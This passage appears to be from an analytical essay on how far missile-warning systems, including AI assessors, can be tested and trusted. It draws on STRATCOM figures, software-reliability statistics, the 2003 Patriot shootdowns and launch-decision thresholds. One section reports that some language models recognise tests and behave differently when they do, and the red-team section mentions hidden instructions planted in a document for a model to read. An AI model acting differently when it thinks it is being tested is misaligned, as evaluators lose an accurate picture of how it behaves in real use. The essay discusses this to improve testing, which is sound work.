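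How the results of separate tests are combined also matters. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that STRATCOM's methods may give nuclear commanders false confidence. The June 2020 instruction he analyses covers nuclear weapons and the orders to use them, not missile warning. It calls for two figures: the probability that a weapon detonates at its target, and the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and carry out every step. But STRATCOM leaves out the second figure when it calculates the probability that a warhead will arrive. In Hayes's example, a weapon that works 90 per cent of the time and crews who succeed 85 per cent of the time give a combined probability of 76.5 per cent.

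STRATCOM prefers end-to-end tests that start with a practice launch order, but it allows the armed services to test a mission in phases when that isn't feasible. Hayes doubts that results from separate phases add up to a realistic total. He also cites Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, who argued in the 1980s that procedures and communications would change so abruptly in a nuclear war that peacetime performance would be a poor guide. Operators would have to improvise, and Hayes notes that they cannot practise this realistically without weakening the controls that prevent an unauthorised launch. He concludes that the figures may create an illusion of control and make a president more inclined to act.

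Hayes is right that leaving out a possible failure makes the total look better. But if Carter was right that nobody can put a meaningful single probability on wartime communications, multiplying by 85 per cent would only produce another misleading number. Hayes's conclusion about presidents is speculation, since he offers no evidence of how any president has responded to these figures. STRATCOM has redacted many of its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how cautious its estimates are. A defender could add that the instruction requires the crew figure for spotting faults and trends, and that the figure can do this without predicting performance in a war.

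General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. He took this as proof of resilience, although he admitted that he could not really explain it. His record, like that of a warning system that has correctly reported no attack for decades, is good evidence of how a system performs in peacetime.

Hayes's argument partly applies to missile warning. Hayes suggests that STRATCOM's ten redacted measures of theatre warning cover things like message delays and how long a second type of sensor takes to confirm a launch. Exercises can measure these well, but a fast warning can still be wrong. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly argues that AI may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of a situation.

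### What a faultless run can prove

Engineers who build flight controls often aim for a failure probability of about one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated that a system this reliable would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing faults does not shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, programmers cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent by removing six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

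Their argument is weaker for systems that people use rarely and can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 16 months. NORAD held about seven display conferences a day around 1980. A program that made one assessment per conference would need about nine years of such testing on one computer, or less than a year on ten. The argument still applies to the software that processes the continuous stream of satellite data, because it handles far more inputs.

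The difficulty in testing the assessment program is finding test cases that have known correct answers and resemble those it will process in use, which nobody can do for real attacks. Computing time need not be the main obstacle.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims of reliability. With Lorenzo Strigini, a colleague at City University in London, he also worked out how little can be inferred about a program's future from a faultless run. If an engineer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees the program run for t years without failing, the chance that it will survive another s years is t/(t + s). After three faultless years, there is an even chance of three more, but only a 9 per cent chance of thirty more.

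Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that a team that follows a standard without measuring reliability where it could may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is compatible with the other results, because a modest reliability claim needs much less testing than a one-in-a-billion claim.

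Engineers can also use what they know about the design. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. Suppose reviewers are 80 per cent sure that a machine misses no more than 1 in 1,000 attacks of the kind in their simulator. They want to be 95 per cent sure that it misses no more than 1 in 100. In the worst case, the 80 per cent belongs to a machine that misses exactly 1 in 1,000, and the other 20 per cent to one that misses very slightly more than 1 in 100. The second machine is bad enough to fail the requirement, but as likely as such a machine can be to get through the tests. After n trials without a miss,

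confidence = 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This gives 91 per cent confidence after 100 trials and 95 per cent after 173. The rule of three, which ignores the reviewers' opinion, requires about 300 trials for 95 per cent. But if the reviewers had been only 50 per cent sure, the method would have needed 326, because it assumes the worst about the remaining 50 per cent. A favourable opinion of the design therefore reduces testing only if it is fairly strong, and the reviewers have to justify it with something other than the tests.

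### Attacks from a simulator

Simulating a mass attack shows whether the software can track hundreds of missiles at once, whether messages get through under that load, and how long the crews take. Peacetime launches seldom test any of these. The simulated load can be fairly realistic because it depends mainly on the number of missiles and how they fly, and engineers can build a large salvo by combining recordings of single launches.

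A simulator is less useful for estimating the hit rate. Suppose a machine recognises all 300 of its simulated attacks, so that the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1 per cent. The limit applies to attacks like those in the simulator. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a real attack would be of that kind, then the hit rate for real attacks is

H = 0.8 × (at least 0.99) + 0.2 × (unknown)

The unknown hit rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so H is between 79 and 100 per cent. A million more faultless trials would raise the lower figure only to 80 per cent. To raise it further, somebody would have to simulate other kinds of attack or find good reasons to think the simulator already covers more than 80 per cent of the possibilities, a percentage that is itself a judgment about enemies' plans.

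An enemy would also choose how to attack, so the machine's average detection rate across simulated attacks is too optimistic. If the machine misses only one scenario in a hundred, but the enemy finds out which one, the machine could miss every attack in that war.

A classifier can also do well in tests for the wrong reason. If all its training attacks came from a simulator and all its harmless launches from real recordings, it might learn to recognise the simulator, perhaps because the simulated plumes are slightly too smooth or their time stamps too regular. It would then identify every new attack from the same simulator but could miss every real one. Testers can check for this by simulating harmless launches too and seeing whether the classifier labels them as attacks.

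### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security has a milder version of the same problem, because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Threat Image Projection is software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, without warning. When a screener reports a threat, the software shows whether it was an inserted picture. It also alerts screeners to inserted pictures they missed, and records the results so that managers can see each screener's hit rate under ordinary working conditions.

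Screeners' hit rate on weapon pictures inserted by the software applies only to weapons like those in its picture library. Screeners may also learn to recognise the pictures, or notice that they look pasted in.

A missile-warning version would insert simulated attacks into the live data after it leaves the sensors, so it would not test the satellites or radars. It would measure how often and how quickly the software and crew together reported the attacks, including when tired officers were working a quiet night shift. Ordinary exercises tend to miss those conditions because everyone knows that an exercise is on. If the crews reported every inserted attack, supporting a claim of a 90 per cent hit rate would take about 30 attacks, and a claim of 99 per cent would take about 300. At one a week, 300 would take nearly six years.

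The danger is that officers would learn to expect tests. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, inserting a simulated attack every week would produce 52,000 false attacks for every real one. An officer who followed Bayes' rule would assume that a convincing attack was a test. An airport screener can make the same assumption and still press the button to report a threat, because the worst result is a short delay for one passenger. When a warning crew reports an attack, it can trigger conference calls and lead bomber crews to start their engines.

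The software could reveal each test at once, but the test would then measure only the crew's first reaction. To find out whether officers would confirm an attack, the software would have to wait several minutes before revealing the test, while the officers believed the attack was real and the report travelled further up the chain. The software could also fail to reveal a test. If it missed 1 inserted attack in 10,000, weekly insertions would cause about 0.005 unexplained attack warnings a year, five times the assumed rate of real attacks. These false alarms would be unusually convincing, like the one caused by exercise data in November 1979, because they were designed to look real. Labelling a real attack as a test would be an even worse failure.

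The idea may be safer to use in theatre warning, where operators must take two actions to release a report in peacetime. The software could insert a single false missile track and reveal it after the first action, before the report was sent. This would measure how often operators overlook a launch, but not how well they recognise the start of a nuclear war. The insertions would have to stop whenever a site commander switched to single-action release in a crisis, so there would be no measurements from the conditions that matter most.

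Another option is to send a copy of the live data, with simulated attacks added, to a separate room with no outgoing lines. This is much safer, but the crew in that room would know they were there for a test.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army had tested its Patriot air-defence system for years before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists six flight tests of the newest Patriot interceptor between late July 2000 and October 2001. Five succeeded and one partly succeeded. During the war, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success.

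But Patriot crews also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three people on board. American units carried out 11 Patriot engagements, according to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, so these two made up 18 per cent of the total.

Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in Iraq, and Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. An exercise with 300 friendly flights and no mistakes would have put the upper limit on the shootdown rate at 1 per cent, which would have allowed 410 shootdowns in Iraq. To show that the rate was below 1 in 20,000, the Army would have needed about 60,000 faultless test flights. The Defense Science Board notes that, with so many aircraft and some 60 Patriot units, units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely errors could happen.

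The fighting also differed from what the designers had prepared for. Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that made sense for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the crews faced nine missiles in 30 days, and the board roughly estimated that there were 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The Tornado was coming in to land in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003 when a Patriot display identified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's actual missiles or on recognising false alarms. If they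 had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The case also shows the limits of component tests. Before the Tornado's engines started, ground staff checked its identification system, which sends a coded reply to show that an aircraft is friendly, and found it working. The system later failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit may not have shown the fault. The Patriot battery could interrogate aircraft in one code but had not loaded another that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Any of these faults might have been harmless by itself.

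After the Tornado accident, commanders tried to give themselves time to recheck a target before firing by keeping the launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this contributed to the next accident. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. Its interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 while searching for the missile.

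Patriot's success against missiles thus carried over from the test range to the war, but it did not avoid friendly aircraft reliably enough in crowded skies. Misleading tests don't fully explain this failure, because the Army had evidence of the problem before the war and did not act on it. The Defense Science Board notes that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley writes that operational tests had produced some of the same kinds of incident, and that he had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper.

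Missile-warning crews have seen decades of ordinary traffic but never a nuclear attack. The Army had the opposite problem, because it could launch as many target missiles as it could afford but could not recreate a month of wartime air traffic.

### Teams that try to fool the machine

Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events went off-script. In a hostile test, an independent team takes events off-script on purpose. It might alter the brightness of a plume, delay one satellite's data, plant a false intelligence report, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will read. Such tests reduce uncertainty about weaknesses that the designers overlooked, including ones a real enemy might look for.

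A team that tries to make a warning system fail needs only one success to prove that a weakness exists. Hundreds of failed attempts prove much less, because they are not a random sample. The rule of three, which estimates an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of trials without a failure, therefore doesn't apply. The machine may be strong, or the team may have lacked time, skill or access to the software. Its members have also never seen a nuclear attack, so they can overlook the same possibilities as the designers.

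An independent test team helps because developers have reasons to test what they expect to work. The team should be able to report to someone who can delay the machine's entry into service. Patriot's history suggests that this matters at least as much as the quality of the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found that some language models can often distinguish a test from real use, and some models have written in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test. An implausible story, unusually tidy data or a question with an obvious right answer may reveal the test. In some experiments, models behaved differently when they identified a test, so their results did not accurately show how they would behave in real use.

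A missile exercise contains many signs that it is not a real attack. Under the theatre-warning procedures that Hayes analysed, operators begin exercise reports with the word "exercise" repeated three times. Organisers could remove this label from a model's copy of the report and keep it in the crew's, but other signs would remain. For example, news articles might have announced the exercise, and the intelligence reports might contain nothing to match the missiles on the screen.

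Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of simulated attacks as exercises and reports an attack every time, because that is what usually happens in such exercises. It mistakes the other 20 per cent for real attacks and reports only half of them. Its hit rate in exercises would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent, but its hit rate in real attacks that it took to be real might be only 50 per cent. The model might also classify a real attack as an exercise and advise the crew to ignore it, because every nuclear missile attack in its training data was fictional or simulated. It could make either error without intending to deceive.

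Replays of famous false alarms have a similar flaw, because a model trained on accounts of the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch may recognise the data and reproduce the right answer from its training. Testers should change the dates, places and other details, or use recordings that nobody has written about.

Testers can also show the model the same evidence with and without signs of a test. If its verdict changes, its exercise score is a poor guide to real use. If the verdict stays the same, that is reassuring only about the signs they tried. Testers can also measure how well the model distinguishes simulated harmless launches from real harmless launches. They cannot do the same for nuclear attacks, because they have only simulated attacks to show it.

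## How to decide with an assessment whose reliability is unknown

Testing cannot establish how often a machine would recognise a real attack, but when a warning comes, someone still has to decide whether to act or wait. Decision theory's simple rule for this choice is to compare the probability of an attack with the harm that each kind of mistake would do.

### The threshold for acting

Let P be the probability of an attack once the warning has come. Let C be the cost of acting wrongly, meaning the extra harm from acting when there is no attack. Let W be the cost of waiting wrongly, meaning the extra harm from waiting when there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − P)C and the expected cost of waiting is PW, so acting is better when PW is larger than (1 − P)C. Rearranging gives

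P > C / (C + W)

If acting on a false warning and failing to act on a real one are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent probability that the warning is real. If acting on a false warning is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so decision-makers must judge how much worse one mistake is than the other, but they don't have to estimate the absolute harm of a nuclear war.

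Marsh argues that no launch policy can make one of these mistakes less likely without making the other more likely. This is true as long as the evidence stays the same, but better evidence can make both less likely.

Starting bomber engines is justified even when the probability of attack is very low. Responding to a false alarm this way wastes fuel, wears the engines and disrupts sleep, with a small risk that the other side notices and takes alarm. Waiting during a real attack could mean losing every bomber on the runway. If that is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold for starting the engines is a 1 in 10,001 chance of attack, or about 0.01 per cent. In the earlier example of a quiet year, the chance of attack after an alarm was 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. A controller could therefore be almost certain that the alarm was false and still be right to start the engines. Hart and Goldwater defended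 Strategic Air Command (SAC) on roughly these grounds, calling the step prudent because aircraft have so little time to escape.

For a nuclear launch, C is enormous, since a mistaken launch would kill millions of people and probably provoke a reply that killed millions more. W is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that waiting adds, such as the loss of missiles in their silos, the possible death of the president before giving an order, and any later strikes that a prompt launch would have prevented. It excludes the people killed by missiles already in flight, which will land whatever the president does. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as waiting wrongly, the threshold is 99 per cent. A president who believed that retaliating an hour later would work just as well would set W at zero, and then only certainty of an attack could justify a launch.

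Waiting can also be temporary. If radar data will arrive in six minutes, W is the harm from a six-minute delay, which may be much smaller than the harm from never responding.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown made a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible steps in 1980. According to Time, he assured President Carter that there was no chance of "irretrievable actions" being taken on ambiguous computer information. This was a promise about how people would behave, and no one could have been certain of it.

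### How the unknown rates affect the choice

The threshold is useful only if someone can compare P with it. In the earlier example of a crisis week, informed people put the chance of attack at 10 per cent before any alarm. The table combines two possible hit rates with two possible false-alarm rates. It assumes a threshold of 0.01 per cent for starting engines and 75 per cent for a launch. The launch threshold would suit a president who thought a mistaken launch three times as bad as waiting wrongly.

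| Hit rate | False alarms | Probability of attack after an alarm | Start engines? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 a year | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 1 a year | 74% | Yes | No, just |
| 99% | 10 a year | 36% | Yes | No |
| 50% | 10 a year | 22% | Yes | No |

The controller can start the engines without knowing either rate, because that is the right choice in every row. But the decision to launch depends on which row is true, unless the president is sufficiently cautious. A president with a threshold of 90 per cent, for example, would wait in all four cases, at least after a single alarm.

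It would be safer to ask whether the decision changes anywhere within the plausible range of reliability than to average over that range, as a Bayesian would. If the decision does change, the president should look for more evidence or for a step that can be undone. Averaging with equal weight on the four cases gives a 44 per cent probability of attack, so the president should wait. But no data support the equal weights, and an adviser who was confident in the machine could choose weights that raise the probability above 75 per cent.

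### The confidence rule of June 1980

Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. Brown explained in his Department of Defense report to Carter that SAC alerted the crews even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

After the faulty chip produced its false missiles, the military changed the rule. A talking paper dated a week after the second June alert, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), states that SAC "will not posture" until it receives medium or high "system confidence" from NORAD, or supporting data directly from the sensors. To posture here means to raise the readiness of forces, for example by sending crews to their aircraft.

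The old rule had suited a system with few false alarms, but false displays appeared three times in the ten days from 28 May to 6 June, a rate of about 110 a year. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that any one of those displays meant an attack was below 1 in 100,000, even if the system never missed a real attack. That is less than a tenth of the threshold assumed above for starting engines, so a quick check was worth making before starting them.

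Accounts differ on whether the new rule let NORAD's assessment alone raise readiness. In Budura's version, it did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent out procedures on 12 and 27 June under which computer-generated data could not raise readiness unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October that the duty officer had to compare the two sources "under most conditions", but they did not list the exceptions. If NORAD had reported medium confidence in the first minute on 9 November 1979, when exercise data had reached its own displays, SAC could have started its engines under Budura's version of the rule but not under the Joint Chiefs' version.

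It is also unclear what "system confidence" measured. Joint Chiefs of Staff memos on the test errors of March 1980 list it separately from NORAD's own confidence or assessment. The natural reading is that system confidence concerned whether the equipment was producing valid data, while the assessment concerned whether North America was under attack. An officer would need both, because a warning system that is working perfectly can still detect a harmless test.

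The same words also describe confidence in the threat itself. Marsh says NORAD's commander reports high confidence when more than one type of sensor confirms a threat. In a timeline from Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, warning teams must report about four minutes after a launch whether they have no, medium or high confidence. Medium or high confidence is enough to notify the president.

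None of these accounts gives a probability for "medium" or "high". If Marsh is right, "high" mainly means that different kinds of sensor agree. To compare that with a threshold of 90 or 99 per cent, someone would need to know how often such agreement would come from a real attack. The levels are better understood as triggers for the next step in a procedure than as estimates of probability.

The 1980 rule therefore used procedure to determine how much officers should trust a warning. An officer frightened by the screen could not start the engines on the screen alone, and one who had come to doubt every alarm still had to take NORAD's confidence report seriously. Brown also worried about officers becoming too doubtful, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

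Following a procedure does not justify trust in the sources it relies on. The rule had officers trust NORAD's judgment and the sensors that SAC could read directly, rather than the display. Those sensors were the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. If a machine-learning model now helped NORAD choose between medium and high confidence, an officer could follow the rule exactly and unknowingly trust the model.

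Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. Nobody they asked disagreed, though they found little or no formal study of the question. The separation makes sense because the assessor supplies P, while the leader who must answer for the response supplies C and W, which set the threshold. A machine that reports "attack" instead of a probability has already compared P with some threshold, so its designers have in effect decided how bad each mistake would be.

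### What each proposal asks people to trust

The oldest safeguard is to wait for a second, independent sensor. Suppose, as before, that radar would confirm 90 per cent of real attacks and only one false alarm in a hundred. Confirmation would then raise the four probabilities in the table from between 22 and 85 per cent to between 96 and 99.8 per cent. Leaders would hardly need to know the first machine's reliability, but they would have to trust that the two sensors fail independently. If shared software or a cyberattack made radar confirm one false alarm in ten, the range after confirmation would be 72 to 98 per cent, and a president with a threshold of 75 or 90 per cent would again be unsure what to do.

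Waiting for radar also uses up time. Marsh calculated how long a president would have left after a second kind of sensor had confirmed the launch and NORAD had assessed it. That time depends on how long a launch order takes to carry out.

| Type of attack | If a launch takes 3 minutes | If a launch takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | 17 to 21 minutes | 14 to 18 minutes |
| Missile from a nearby submarine | 0 to 3 minutes | No time |

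These figures are from 1985, and the radars and software have changed since. They still show why an absolute requirement for confirmation is easier to accept for land-based missiles than for a submarine near the coast. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, an opinion column defending land-based missiles, Huessy says that one kind of sensor is never sufficient. But an Air Force officer wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1985 that no significant action follows until a second source verifies the launch, except when there is "early, substantial single-source evidence". Such an exception would probably apply to the kind of warning a president would find hardest to judge.

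Officers can also check a warning only if they can see the raw sensor data. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who used to compare each warning with that data. New machine-learning tools have made it inaccessible, and he has less than two minutes to report. A modernised system could plausibly lose the 1980 safeguard in this way without anyone deciding to abolish it.

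Another proposal would use AI only to look for mistakes. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) suggests training an algorithm on past false alerts to look for evidence during a crisis that no attack is happening. Its great advantage over a machine that recognises attacks is that real examples of false alarms exist. If the program reports that a second satellite detected nothing, or that the missile count matches a known fault, an officer can check the claim without having to trust the program.

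When the program finds no mistake, it can make a launch more likely, even though its designers meant it to help prevent one. Suppose it finds a mistake in 90 per cent of false alarms and would wrongly find one in 20 per cent of real attacks. A reported mistake then divides the odds of an attack by 4.5, but a report of no mistake multiplies them by 8. Developers could estimate the 90 per cent from old recordings, but they would need real attacks to estimate the 20 per cent. That figure might be much higher, because an eloquent program might find an innocent explanation for any attack.

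Sankaran's historical models are Petrov and Leonard Perroots. Perroots was an American general who did not raise readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983, although parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. An official American review later called his recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If that is fair, his judgment is a poor model for software, because he was right without knowing the facts that made the decision dangerous.

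Drills with staged AI failures would train the crew rather than change the machine. Instructors would sometimes make the assistant miss an attack or report one that isn't happening, then show the crew what had happened. In the experiment modelled on Petrov, people who had seen one failure were much less likely to follow the final recommendation, which was false. But the error rate crews learn to expect would depend on the instructors' choice of failures. If the assistant is wrong in a quarter of the exercises, crews will expect it to be wrong about a quarter of the time, though the real rate could be far higher or lower. Instructors would also need to include exercises in which the assistant gives a surprising but correct assessment, because otherwise they may only be teaching people to ignore it. Presidents and their advisers would have to take part as well, since they see so few of the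 false alarms that crews deal with every day.

Banning AI from the assessment would remove the need to trust it there. Falcone and colleagues give reasons that would support a ban. Developers must train a model on simulated attacks, which depend on intelligence about foreign missiles, and a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Falcone and colleagues do not propose a ban, because they expect machine learning to help crews with the growing quantity of data.

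A ban would also have to specify which stages of the warning process it covers. The filter that removes false tracks runs before anybody makes an assessment, but it determines what the assessors see. If a rule kept language models out of NORAD's conference calls but allowed any software upstream, people would still be trusting a machine whenever it showed them no attack. And a ban would not improve older programs or tired officers, whose hit rate against a real attack is equally unknown.

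### Ending the plan to launch before warheads land

The remaining proposal would change the decision so that less depends on the warning. Falcone and colleagues write that the United States adopted a "launch-under-attack" posture in 1979, which lets the president launch land-based missiles while an enemy's missiles are still in the air. They want to replace it with "decide-under-attack", an idea they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could give an order that takes effect later and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost contact with the forces, the forces would still carry out the order.

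Giving an order that can be cancelled requires less trust in the warning but more in communications, because a mistaken order leads to war unless the cancellation gets through. Falcone and colleagues reply that a false warning would be followed by no nuclear damage, so other ways of sending the cancellation should still work. They concede that an enemy might fake a signal across several systems and then disrupt communications.

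A delayed order could also tempt a president to act sooner. If one cancellation in 1,000 would fail, the expected harm from a mistaken delayed order is a thousandth of that from a mistaken immediate launch. For a president whose launch threshold is 99 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent if the delayed order protected as much as an immediate launch. That might be reasonable for a single alarm, but the president would give such orders far more often, and each would carry some risk of a failed cancellation.

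A stricter version would rule out any launch until nuclear weapons had exploded. The president would then rely on explosion sensors, which have their own reporting system. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's instruction requires an assessment of each detonation even if commanders have already confirmed an attack. An explosion removes the largest doubt, though it does not prove who was responsible. Officers would still use early warning to launch bombers and move leaders to safety, because even an unreliable warning can be good enough for those steps.

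Supporters of prompt launch object that waiting could make an attack more attractive. If an enemy expected to destroy the missiles in their silos and kill the president before any order went out, striking first might look like a way to win. If the president can launch promptly, the enemy might hit empty silos and suffer full retaliation. Marsh also warns that a president who hesitates gives the attacker time to strike again and disrupt the response. Supporters see prompt launch as a way to deter attacks, and they hope it never has to be used.

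Critics reply that enough weapons would survive. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of the silo-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. American submarines at sea would also be hard to find. Even Huessy, who wants to keep the land-based missiles, says that American forces "can always wait" and that the certainty of a response matters more than its speed. The two sides still disagree about whether to keep prompt launch available for an extreme case. Falcone and colleagues think merely having the option pressures a president to use it.

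The threshold formula cannot settle this, because it applies only once an alarm sounds and leaves out attacks that the option of prompt launch has already prevented. As a rough calculation, suppose that keeping the option lowers the yearly chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, a reduction of 1 in 10,000. If a war started by mistake is as bad as one started on purpose, supporters need to show that the option adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. With one serious false alarm a year, presidents would have to reject more than 9,999 of every 10,000 such alarms.

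Barrett and colleagues gave a range for the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Its low end, 0.02 per cent, is twice that limit, though it includes Russian mistakes. Nobody has measured how many attacks prompt launch prevents, and if it prevented half of them, the allowance for mistakes would be five times as large. The deterrence case could therefore be right, but it needs fairly strong assumptions about both enemies and presidents, and unreliable warnings weaken it.

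### What laws and commitments require

Under US law and practice, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no statute sets a minimum level of confidence in a warning. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. That principle applies after the warning has been assessed and the president has decided.

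The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review covered more of the process, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly includes assessing a missile warning, but a later president can replace such a policy without asking Congress. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement. These texts all predate 2025, and later laws or policies may have changed the position.

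None of them sets a standard for how reliable the advice behind a human's decision must be. An officer could read a machine's assessment aloud to the president, who could then order a launch, and a human would still have made the decision. Congress came closer when its defence act for fiscal year 2022 ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command system and the missile warning system. Such a review can find faults, but it does not establish how reliable an AI adviser must be before anyone may use it. The rule of June 1980 was more specific, at least for bomber crews, because it named the evidence an officer needed before sending them to their aircraft.
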